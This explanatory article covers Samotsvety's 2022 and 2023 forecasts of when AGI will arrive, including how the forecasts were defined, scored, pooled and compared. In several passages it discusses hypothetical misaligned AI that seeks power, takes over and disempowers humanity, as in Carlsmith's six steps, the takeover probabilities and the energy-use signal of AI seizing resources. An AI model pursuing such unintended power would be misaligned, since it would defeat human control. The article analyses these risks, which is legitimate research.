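# Samotsvety's forecasts of when AGI will arrive

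## Who are the Samotsvety forecasters, and why did they forecast AGI?

Samotsvety is a small international group of forecasters, who assign numerical probabilities to future events and track how accurate their forecasts are. Its members became known through forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology. In September 2022 and January 2023, the group published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI loosely means AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, though the two rounds of forecasts used different definitions.

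### How the group formed

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety. As a team, they won the 2020 and 2021 team competitions on Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER. An INFER article excerpted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions* credits part of Sempere's success to regular meetings with the other two, where they discussed questions from different angles.

The three then invited others. According to Samotsvety, they looked for very strong records of accuracy and sensible comments. Most recruits came from Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can submit predictions, and a few came from INFER and from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections instead. That tilted the membership towards effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members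 worry about AI catastrophe. Six of the eleven people who forecast in 2022 had been highly engaged in EA before they joined. Most of the other five had had little to do with it, though several people became more involved afterwards.

Only some of Samotsvety's members are superforecasters, though writers often use the word for the whole group. It dates from a forecasting tournament whose organisers ranked everyone by performance and gave the name to the top 60, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. The word is now a trademark of the company Good Judgment. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that the company recruits new superforecasters through Good Judgment Open. In September 2022 Samotsvety said it had "a few" superforecasters. Its *Team achievements* page, whose profiles are mostly dated May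 2023, lists sixteen people. Eight of them hold the title, but none of the three founders does.

Samotsvety had forecast a grim subject before AGI. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, eight forecasters estimated the risk that a nuclear explosion would kill a person in London within the next month. Samotsvety's pooled estimate was 24 in a million. Both that question and the AGI questions have few past cases to count, so the forecasters have to rely on judgement.

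### What a forecast is, and how to score one

A probability forecast is a forecaster's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is. The journalist Dylan Matthews, writing for the news site Vox, sat in on one of the group's Saturday calls, and (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it’s about the future* reprints the opening of his account. That day the group forecast whether China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. Two members said 8%, one said 17%, another said 15–20%, and the highest answer was 24%. Matthews's own estimate was 5%, which he found embarrassingly low.

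A forecaster's probabilities can be tested only over many questions, because no single outcome can show that 8% was right and 24% was wrong. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 50% chance, about fifty of them should happen. A forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is well calibrated.

The Brier score turns the test into arithmetic. For a yes-or-no question, take the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. Lower is better. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and seven of the ten happen:

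- Anna says 70% every time. She scores 0.09 on each event that happens and 0.49 on each that does not, an average of 0.21.
- Ben says 50% every time and averages 0.25.
- Carla says 100% every time. She scores a perfect 0 on seven events and the worst possible 1 on three, an average of 0.30.

Carla's certainty hurts her score more than Ben's noncommittal forecasts hurt his. Anna is well calibrated, but good forecasters also need to distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't, and she has no idea which seven will. Someone who could tell, and said 90% for those seven and 10% for the rest, would average 0.01.

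Real scores look less dramatic than those in the example. Yagudin's Brier score on Good Judgment Open was 0.185, against a median of 0.275. (That site adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double those in the example.) A forecast about 2100 can't be scored this way until the outcome is known.

A forecaster can give the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, such as 30% by 2040, or the date by which it will have a fixed probability of having arrived. The median year is the date for a probability of 50%. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040, 50% by 2055 and 70% by 2090 has a median year of 2055. They think AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, so the median is not a prediction that it will arrive in 2055. The 2022 round asked only for probabilities by fixed dates, while the 2023 round asked for both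 kinds of answer.

### The 2022 request: a forum comment and a foundation

The first round of forecasts grew out of a book review. On 1 September 2022, Lifland posted *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022), which criticised the philosopher William MacAskill's new book for giving only about a 3% chance of a takeover this century by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Lifland put the chance at 35%. The review's argument relied in small part on the opinions of the other Samotsvety forecasters. Lifland had expected them to be very sceptical, but almost all seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

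The next day Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked in the comments whether Lifland could share the group's forecasts of AI takeover and of timelines, meaning when advanced AI will arrive. Lifland replied within half an hour that the group had some numbers, but the records were poor, some members had missed some of the sessions, and the forecasts ran to 2070 while the review dealt with 2100. Lifland offered to try to get new forecasts within a week or so.

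A second request reached the group separately. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November, wanted forecasts on three questions about AGI. Lifland surveyed the members on everything at once, which made five questions in all:

- the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 (for Wildeford);
- the chance by 2100 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did (for Wildeford);
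- the chance of AGI within the next 20 years (for the Foundation);
- the chance of AGI by 2100 (for the Foundation);
- the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 (for the Foundation).

Only two of the five questions were about when AGI itself would arrive, and both clients also wanted to know about the danger. Lifland posted the answers on 9 September, only a week after Wildeford's comment, and left out the reasons because the forecasters had no time to write them up. The only detailed reasoning in public was Lifland's own, in the book review.

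### The 2023 request: a literature review

In the second round, the group forecast only when AGI would arrive, dropping the earlier questions about takeover and catastrophe. Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, was comparing the main published forecasts of transformative AI, some from explicit models and some from human judgement, and asked Samotsvety to update its estimate. Members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss their predictions. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published the results on 24 January in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*.

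*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), published by Epoch AI, is dated 17 January, four days before the group met, although Yagudin and colleagues called it "upcoming". Epoch AI explains in a note that the review first came out before the new forecasts and that its numbers now reflect them. David Atkinson, who co-wrote the review, was still making the change on 26 January, when he described his method in a comment under the group's post. The review therefore now shows the 2023 figures instead of those from September 2022.

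### What the members knew about AI

Most of the forecasters were generalists, and their common grounding in the subject came largely from one document: *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at the tasks important for gaining power, that make plans and act on them, and that model the world well enough for those plans to work.
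2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity.
6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

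A reader gives each of the six steps a probability and multiplies them together. In the book review, with the deadline moved to 2100, Lifland gave 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to about 35%.

Samotsvety said in 2022 that most of its forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report, and that those short of time might have only skimmed it or watched a presentation of it. The group also went through the report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Lifland guessed that fewer than one in five people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done anything equivalent. But only the first of Carlsmith's steps concerns timing, so the group spent most of those meetings on whether advanced AI would be dangerous and much less on when it would arrive. The members also all started from the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had studied the question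 separately.

About five of the forecasters had, in Lifland's words, "some level of AI expertise". Lifland had researched adversarial robustness (how well AI systems hold up against inputs designed to fool them) in the last year of an undergraduate degree, then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning. Alex Lyzhov was studying for a doctorate in machine learning at New York University and forecast mainly on AI questions. In the book review, Lifland warned against giving generalists' views too much weight relative to those of people with good judgement who had engaged with the subject for years.

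### Who took part

Thirteen people are listed as authors or in the acknowledgements of the two rounds. The backgrounds in this table come from the group's team page, so they describe most of the members as they were in 2023.

| Person | Background | Superforecaster | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolga Bilge | Mathematics student | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juan Cambeiro | Epidemiology student; analyst for Metaculus | Yes | Yes | No |
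| Molly Hickman | Data analyst, Forecasting Research Institute | No | Yes | No |
| Aaron Ho | No profile on the team page | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Greg Justice | Business student | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vidur Kapur | Degrees in medicine and public health | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jared Leibowich | Data scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli Lifland | Works on AI alignment; writes the blog Foxy Scout | No | Yes | Yes |
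| Alex Lyzhov | Doctoral student in machine learning | No | Yes | No |
| Jonathan Mann | Works in finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuño Sempere | Independent consultant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pablo Stafforini | Philosopher by training; encyclopedia editor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misha Yagudin | Runs the research organisation Arb Research | No | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means slightly different things in the last two columns. All eleven people in the 2022 column submitted forecasts. In 2023, Yagudin and colleagues thanked ten people for "contributing to the discussion and/or submitting forecasts" but published only eight forecasts, so at least two of the ten took part without a published forecast. The forecasts are labeled F1 and F3 to F9, without names, and the missing F2 may not correspond to anyone. Only Ho and Kapur were new in 2023, so at least six of the eight forecasts must have come from people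 who also submitted forecasts in 2022.

The three who dropped out included Lyzhov, the only doctoral student in machine learning. Samotsvety noted that the second round could also have been distorted if members who already found AI important or interesting were the most likely to join the discussion.

The two publications are:

- 9 September 2022: *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, by Lifland, with pooled answers from eleven forecasters to five questions.
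- 24 January 2023: *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, by Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, with eight individual forecasts and their averages.

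## What did the forecasters mean by AGI?

In the 2022 round, the forecasters defined AGI by how much AI had changed the world, but for the 2023 round they switched to whether an AI could convince sceptical judges that it was a person.

### The 2022 definition: an effect on the world

The FTX Foundation supplied the 2022 definition. Samotsvety published a one-sentence version and linked to the full text. Two weeks later the Future Fund, the Foundation's grant-making programme, announced large cash prizes for work that would change its views on AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) contains a longer definition with the same key phrase. William MacAskill, whose book had prompted the first round, was one of its five authors.

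The forecasters defined AGI by comparison with an imagined world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. The program can differ from job to job, and some companies in that world consist entirely of AI managers and AI workers. AGI has arrived once AI changes the real world, economically or otherwise, as profoundly as it would change the imagined one.

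The imagined world therefore serves only to show how large AI's effect must be. AI that could not replace people in every job, such as those that involve emotional support, could still qualify as AGI if its effect were large enough. Beckstead and colleagues thought that PASTA, Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that automates scientific and technological progress, would probably count. They also warned against relying on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because AI that caused human extinction would automatically count as AGI even though output might not rise sharply.

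Beckstead and colleagues guessed that the transformation in the imagined world would be "pretty large" and let entrants make their own assumptions about its size, so the threshold for AGI depends on each forecaster's view of economics. Suppose one forecaster thinks full automation would raise economic growth to 6% a year, and another thinks 30%. If AI then raised growth to 7%, the first would say that AGI had arrived and the second would say that it was still far off. They could agree on everything AI will do in the next 20 years and still give different probabilities of AGI. The vagueness mattered less for the prizes, because they were for changing the Fund's mind, which didn't require anyone to decide whether AGI had arrived.

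### Transformative AI in the same survey

The 2022 survey also asked about transformative AI (TAI). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a detailed definition of the term, under which AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that becomes the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
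- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky wanted TAI to be a broader term than AGI, which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. An AI might transform the world through science alone and lack many other human abilities. But the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI also depends on the AI's effects, which brings it close to TAI. PASTA could meet both definitions. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky writes of AI "PASTA-like enough" to be transformative. Lifland also seems to have treated AGI and TAI as close. In the comments under Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts, Lifland gave "~AGI" by 2100 the same probability as TAI.

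The two questions differed more in how they handled other catastrophes. The TAI question asked for the probability "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", so forecasters had to assume that no nuclear war or pandemic would end AI development first. The questions about when AGI would arrive had no such condition. If a forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of arriving barring catastrophe, and that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe coming first, the unconditional probability is 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. An AGI forecast from this survey could therefore be lower than the TAI forecast even if the forecaster thought AGI and TAI were the same thing.

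### The 2023 definition: an adversarial Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which judges talk to a machine and to people, and try to tell which is which. For the 2023 round, Samotsvety said that AGI would arrive when someone developed a system capable of passing a hard version of this test:

- The test is adversarial. The judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the human participants, or confederates, try in good faith to show that they are human.
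- The AI is up against a "top-5%" human, who answers general and specific knowledge questions better than 95% of the population.
- That human has access to experts on various topics.
- To pass, the AI must seem more human than at least a third of the confederates to at least half of the judges.

Nobody has to run the test, because the definition requires only that a system could pass.

The role of the top-5% human is unclear. If this person is a confederate, access to experts seems to help little, since correct answers to hard questions don't make anyone sound more human. An AI is more likely to reveal itself by knowing too much. If the person is a judge, the experts could help a lot by suggesting questions that expose AIs. The phrase may be meant mainly to indicate how capable the AI should be.

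The passing rule is easier to follow with an example. Suppose that ten judges each talk to the AI and to six humans, then rank all seven from most to least human. A third of six is two, so the AI needs at least five judges to rank two or more humans below it. The judges give these results:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans ranked below the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

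The AI passes because judges 6 to 10 each ranked it above at least two humans. The rule is lenient in that the AI ranked higher in only 15 of its 60 comparisons with a human, and could have passed with 10. If the judges could not tell the AI from a human, and each ranked the seven at random, the AI would rank higher in about half of the comparisons and would pass about 96% of the time.

An AI can also do well overall and still fail under this rule. If four judges ranked the AI above all six humans and the other six judges each ranked it above only one, it would win 30 of the 60 comparisons but fail, because it has to be fairly convincing to half the panel.

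Samotsvety based the definition on Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). *AGI When?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, quotes the reasoning behind it. In theory, an AI could hardly pass such a test without extensive knowledge of the world, common sense, skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as humans.

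The 2023 definition keeps the word "adversarial" but drops "long" and "informed". On Metaculus, "long" means at least two hours of conversation, and "informed" means that the judges and confederates all have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails. Barnett's early wording also required the AI to beat only a fifth of the confederates instead of a third. Rounding up to whole people, the AI would need to beat two of six confederates under either rule, but with five confederates it would need to beat one under Barnett's rule and two under Samotsvety's.

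The length of the conversation matters a lot. One trader on Manifold pointed to a study in which people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations. Another trader replied that this was certainly not a high-quality Turing test. The definition sets no minimum length and does not require the judges to know anything about AI, though Samotsvety's forecasters could have followed the link to Metaculus and assumed a two-hour test with expert judges.

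### Where the definitions disagree

Some imaginary AIs would count as AGI under one definition but not the other:

| Imaginary AI | 2022 definition | 2023 definition, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Transforms the economy, but judges always unmask it by a verbal quirk | AGI | Not AGI |
| Passes the test, but costs $10,000 an hour to run | Probably not AGI | AGI |
| Does all remote work, but no physical work | Unclear | AGI if it can also pass for human |
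| Causes human extinction, but could not pass for human | AGI | Not AGI |

Sempere wrote about the quirky AI in the blog post *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (2023) on 21 January, the day the group met. The title refers to the test for detecting androids in the film *Blade Runner*. Sempere suggested that language models might always give themselves away somehow. They might write blandly, overuse certain phrases, miss jokes or poorly understand things people seldom discuss, such as shame and intimate fears. But such flaws may hardly reduce the models' value. For example, Sempere had used the image model DALL-E 2 to add a white shirt to a portrait and was using the result on social media, even though such models had trouble with details such as teeth.

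Traders on Manifold raised the related problem that an AI trained to be honest may never pass, however intelligent it is, because it would have to lie about being human. One of them argued that the test is deliberately biased against AI. Imitating a human precisely takes much more than intelligence, so a pass would leave no doubt that the AI was intelligent. By the same reasoning, a failure would be weak evidence about how capable the AI was.

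The expensive AI costs 400 times the $25 an hour in the Foundation's imagined world, so it could not replace many workers. It might still qualify as AGI under the 2022 definition if a few copies, working on the most valuable research problems, made discoveries that transformed the world.

The remote worker is harder to classify. In the imagined world, AI does every job, including physical ones, but the definition requires only a comparable effect. A forecaster might say the remote worker qualifies if they think AI engineers would soon design robots for the physical work, but might disagree if they expect factories and building sites to hold the economy back for decades. Under the 2023 definition, physical ability is irrelevant because the test is a conversation.

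A tournament held in 2022 suggests that the choice of definition can change forecasts enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, spend four months forecasting catastrophic risks, then sent them a follow-up survey. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the superforecasters' median answers to three questions:

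- They gave a 50% chance by 2060 of "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and do well at answering questions, programming and an Atari game.
- They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with almost the same definition as the FTX Foundation's.
- They gave a 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070. The survey defined TAI as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

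The superforecasters thought AI was far more likely to pass a set of tests than to replace human labour. They also thought TAI was less likely than AGI, although Karnofsky had intended TAI to be the less restrictive term.

Part of the gap may come from incentives, since the "advanced AI" question was in the tournament, which rewarded accuracy, and the other two were in the follow-up survey, which did not. The survey answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

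### The objection from the forum

A commenter called aogara replied to Samotsvety's 2023 post on the day it came out, calling the adversarial Turing test an odd thing to forecast. Judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it could transform the economy or take over the world. An AI that passed might also have little economic effect, because of regulation or cost, and might pose no threat to humanity. Aogara wanted forecasts of other things:

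- Economic growth, or AI's share of the inputs to the economy. Anyone can check these figures each year, though they may lag behind what the most advanced AI can do.
- Existential risk itself, such as the date when humans lose control or the "point of no return" before it. This could come before AI met any definition of AGI.
- The first year in which the world uses at least 30% more energy than in any previous year, another of Barnett's Metaculus questions. If AI overpowered humanity and seized the world's resources, the economy might collapse while energy use soared.

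Aogara added that forecasts of both growth and energy use might reveal a forecaster's estimate of existential risk, because a takeover could show up in energy use but not in growth.

Yagudin agreed with the criticism but pointed out that the group had anticipated it. The post acknowledged that the definition was imperfect, and the forecasters had instructions to interpret it "in spirit" rather than "as is" to avoid annoying edge cases. Sempere objected to using gross domestic product (GDP) because it misses much of the value people create. Wikipedia, for instance, adds far less to GDP than it is worth. Sempere also expected GPT-3 and its successors to run into the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use more of it.

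Sempere's criticism of GDP is fair, but it doesn't apply to energy use or existential risk. Samotsvety had already forecast takeover and catastrophe in 2022, which covered part of what aogara wanted. A week later aogara accepted Yagudin's answer but still thought that people treat AGI too much as a single thing. Language, robotics and computer vision could advance at different speeds, so aogara wanted separate forecasts for them. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly calls AGI and TAI bad things to forecast, mostly because they are vague or miss what people care about. But its author had no answer for what to forecast instead.

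### What reading "in spirit" gains and costs

The instruction made the 2023 forecasts more useful at the time. Epoch wanted to compare them with forecasts of transformative AI, and a literal forecast might have depended mostly on how long chatbots would keep overusing certain phrases.

But Samotsvety did not say what the spirit was. Sempere's blog post suggests that it was real-world impact, while the phrase about a top-5% human with access to experts suggests that it was intellectual ability. The AI with the verbal quirk would count as AGI under either reading, but the one that costs $10,000 an hour would count only if the spirit was intellectual ability. The forecasters may therefore have answered slightly different questions, and nobody can tell how much of their disagreement was about AI and how much was about the meaning of "AGI".

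The forecasts are also harder to score. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI does most office work but judges can still tell it from a human, and that a forecaster had given AGI a 25% chance by then. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.56 if this AI counts as AGI and 0.06 if it doesn't. Whoever decides will already know every forecast, and could choose the definition that favours the forecaster they prefer.

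Samotsvety could have reduced the problem by deciding a few hard cases in advance or by naming someone to judge them. The tournament's organisers named a judge for one question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a certain date. Metaculus lets its administrators decide its Turing test question. Samotsvety named nobody, so anyone who scores the 2023 forecasts must first choose a reading and should say which.

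## What did the group forecast in September 2022?

In September 2022, the group's pooled forecast gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. Lifland surveyed eleven members and combined their answers after dropping the highest and the lowest on each question. AGI here means AI that changes the world about as much as cheap AI fully able to replace human labour would. Samotsvety published these results:

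| Question | All eleven | Five less involved in EA | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% and 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% and 80% |
| TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45% and 99.5% |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% and 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% and 98% |

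The last two questions are about danger rather than timing. The 38% is higher than the 25% partly because it is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, and partly because it covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, not just a takeover.

### What the AGI answers imply

The 20 years end in September 2042. The two pooled figures imply a 41% chance that AGI arrives between then and 2100, and a 27% chance that it arrives later or never. If AGI has not arrived by September 2042, its chance of arriving by 2100 is therefore 41 out of 68, or about 60%. These estimates are approximate because Lifland pooled each question separately, so they may not match what any one forecaster believed.

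The survey had no questions about 2030, 2050 or the median year. The pooled answers show only that the median falls between 2042 and 2100. It is even harder to infer a probability for 2030, because two forecasters who both say 32% by 2042 could disagree widely about the earlier date. One might expect steady progress and say 15%, while the other might think AGI needs at least another decade of research and say 1%.

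The closest thing to a short-term forecast came from Lifland alone, whose book review gave TAI a 10–15% chance within ten years. The review also explained why Lifland gave TAI an 80% chance by 2100, almost the same as the group's 81%:

- Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report estimated when developers could afford enough computation to build TAI. On one very demanding assumption, they would have to match all the computation that animals' brains had done in the history of evolution. Even then, the report gave TAI a 50% chance by 2100, which Lifland treated as a rough lower bound.
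- Training AI with human feedback on many different tasks already seemed a plausible route to TAI, and researchers would have almost 80 years to improve it.
- AI was starting to speed up AI research.
- Many of the people who had studied the question most gave at least 67%.

Lifland could imagine ending up anywhere from 60% to 90% after more thought. The other ten forecasters may have had quite different reasons. In the comments under the forecasts, Yagudin mentioned a survey of researchers who work on AI and language. Only 17% thought scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve every important practical problem in their field. Yagudin was surprised by this and came to think early AGI somewhat less likely.

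### How much the forecasters disagreed

One forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and another gave it 70%. The group disagreed less about whether it would arrive by 2100, and even the most sceptical forecaster gave that a 45% chance.

The forecaster who said 70% within 20 years must have said between 70% and 80% by 2100, since nobody said more than 80%. Even at 80%, this person would have given AGI only a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2100 if it had not arrived by 2042, compared with 60% for the group. The forecaster may have thought that progress would stall if the methods of 2022 did not lead to AGI fairly quickly, or that a catastrophe would probably come first.

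Outsiders know only the highest and lowest answers to each question, because Lifland did not publish the rest. Lifland dropped those two before pooling, so each pooled figure summarises nine answers that are not public. A commenter suggested a histogram, which would have shown whether the nine clustered together or split into groups. Lifland said only that on a few questions there were one or two outliers at each end and the rest were fairly close together.

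Another reader asked whether such wide ranges were normal. Lifland thought they were common on questions this hard, because people's intuitions differ deeply. He said a narrow range might have been a sign of herding, in which forecasters move towards each other's answers. Yagudin added that even one person's estimate can fluctuate a lot. Carlsmith had said that his estimate of the risk from AI varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

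### Why TAI came out likelier than AGI

The group's pooled forecast for TAI by 2100 was 81%, higher than any individual forecast for AGI by 2100, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing. The most likely reason is that only the TAI question was conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

An example with 100 equally likely futures shows how excluding catastrophes changes the forecast. In 10 of them, a nuclear war or a pandemic ends AI development before TAI arrives. In 73, TAI arrives by 2100. In the other 17, there is no such catastrophe but TAI takes longer. The unconditional probability of TAI by 2100 is therefore 73%. A forecast "barring pre-TAI catastrophe" excludes the 10 futures with a catastrophe, so the probability becomes 73 out of 90, or 81%.

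The results in this example match the group's two pooled figures, 73% and 81%. If the forecasters considered AGI and TAI the same, a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe would explain the whole gap. The five members less involved in EA gave 77% and 86%, which also implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe. But some forecasters may have thought that AI could be transformative without having as large an effect as AGI, and the survey data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

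The highest answers are further apart, at 99.5% for TAI and 80% for AGI. Whoever gave 99.5% must have thought either that TAI was easier to reach than AGI or that there was at least a 20% chance of a catastrophe coming first.

The 38% for existential catastrophe is also conditional, on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe is 38% multiplied by the chance of AGI by 2070. Lifland did not ask for that last figure, but it should lie between the 32% for 2042 and the 73% for 2100, which gives a result between about 12% and 28%.

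### The five members from outside effective altruism

People in the EA movement often expect AGI early and worry about it, so a group with many EA members might share those views for social reasons. To check for this, Lifland separately pooled the answers of the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining the group.

The five gave AGI a lower chance than the full group within 20 years (26% against 32%) but a higher chance by 2100 (77% against 73%). If the EA members were simply biased towards expecting AGI, the five should have been lower on both. Less worry about nuclear war or pandemics doesn't explain their higher forecast for 2100, because they also gave a higher probability of TAI, and that question excluded such catastrophes.

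The full group includes the five, so these comparisons understate how much the five differed from the other six. If we work backwards from the pooled figures and ignore that Lifland dropped some answers, the six would have given AGI about a 38% chance within 20 years and 69% by 2100. The same rough method puts their estimate of the chance of a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 38%, compared with 14% for the five. The members' backgrounds seem to have affected how dangerous they thought AI would be more than when they expected AGI.

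With only five people, though, one person's answer can change the result noticeably. Suppose they gave AGI chances of 10%, 20%, 25%, 35% and 60% within 20 years. Dropping the highest and lowest and pooling the other three by Lifland's method gives 26%. If the person who said 35% had said 55% instead, the result would be 32%, the same as the full group's published figure. The differences of four to six points on the AGI questions could therefore easily be due to chance.

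The check could still have exposed a very large bias. The five gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with the group's 32%, so the group's view that AGI might well arrive in that time did not depend on people who were already highly engaged in EA. If the five had given 3%, the group's forecast would have looked like the opinion of its EA members.

But the five were not independent of the movement by the time they answered. They had joined a group with EA members, most of the group had read the same report by Carlsmith, and several of the five had become more involved in EA. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, describes a related worry about which arguments people discover and pass on. The essay is about high estimates of existential risk, but the same selection of arguments could affect forecasts of when AGI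 will arrive. If people who expect AGI soon write most of the long reports about it, newcomers who read those reports will see more arguments for that view, whether or not they have heard of EA.

### The Future Fund's own probabilities

The FTX Foundation's Future Fund announced its prizes two weeks after the group published its forecasts, and gave its own probabilities in the announcement. According to a footnote, these were the probabilities of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the Fund, and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its funders. Superforecasters working with Good Judgment later answered almost the same questions, and their median answers date from May 2023.

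| Question | The eleven, September 2022 | Future Fund, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within about 20 years | 32% | 20% | 12% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| Existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 15% | 6% |

The Fund and the superforecasters answered slightly different questions from the group. Their deadline for the first question was 1 January 2043, about four months after the group's. For catastrophe, they counted only cases in which people lose control of AGI, which explains some of the difference in the last row.

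Almost all of the disagreement between Beckstead and the group was about the first 20 years. Beckstead's figures imply a 40% chance of AGI arriving between 2043 and 2100, and the group's imply 41%. Beckstead imagined the yearly probability of AGI arriving as falling steadily to about half its initial level by 2100. If it started at about 1% and fell to about 0.5%, the total would be roughly 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100.

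Beckstead expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for decades, but was less sure they would still be improving late in the century. Beckstead started partly from Tom Davidson's method, which estimates the chance of AGI before considering detailed evidence about the technology and gave 8% by 2036. After recent progress in deep learning, Beckstead did not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date seemed strong enough to change the estimate much.

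The Fund offered $500,000 for analysis that moved its 20% down to 10% or up to 45%. Even if Beckstead had adopted the group's 32%, the change would have been too small to win. The group's 38% for catastrophe was above the upper threshold of 35% for the Fund's narrower question. However, the group's existing forecasts were ineligible because the Fund accepted only work published after the announcement.

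The superforecasters' medians of 12% and 60% were further from the group's forecasts than Beckstead's were, but still within the range of the group members' answers. Good Judgment took the medians after the superforecasters had questioned each other's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts. By then they had seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they still put the chance of AGI by 2043 at less than half the group's figure from the previous September.

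## What did the group forecast in January 2023, and how far had it moved?

In January 2023, the group's average forecast was a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. For this forecast, AGI meant AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test, with the definition read "in spirit". In September 2022, the group had forecast a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, using a definition based on AI's effect on the world. The January figures imply a little over 50% by the same date.

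### The eight forecasts

Each forecaster gave three probabilities and three dates. Samotsvety published them without names:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | None |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
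| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | None |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

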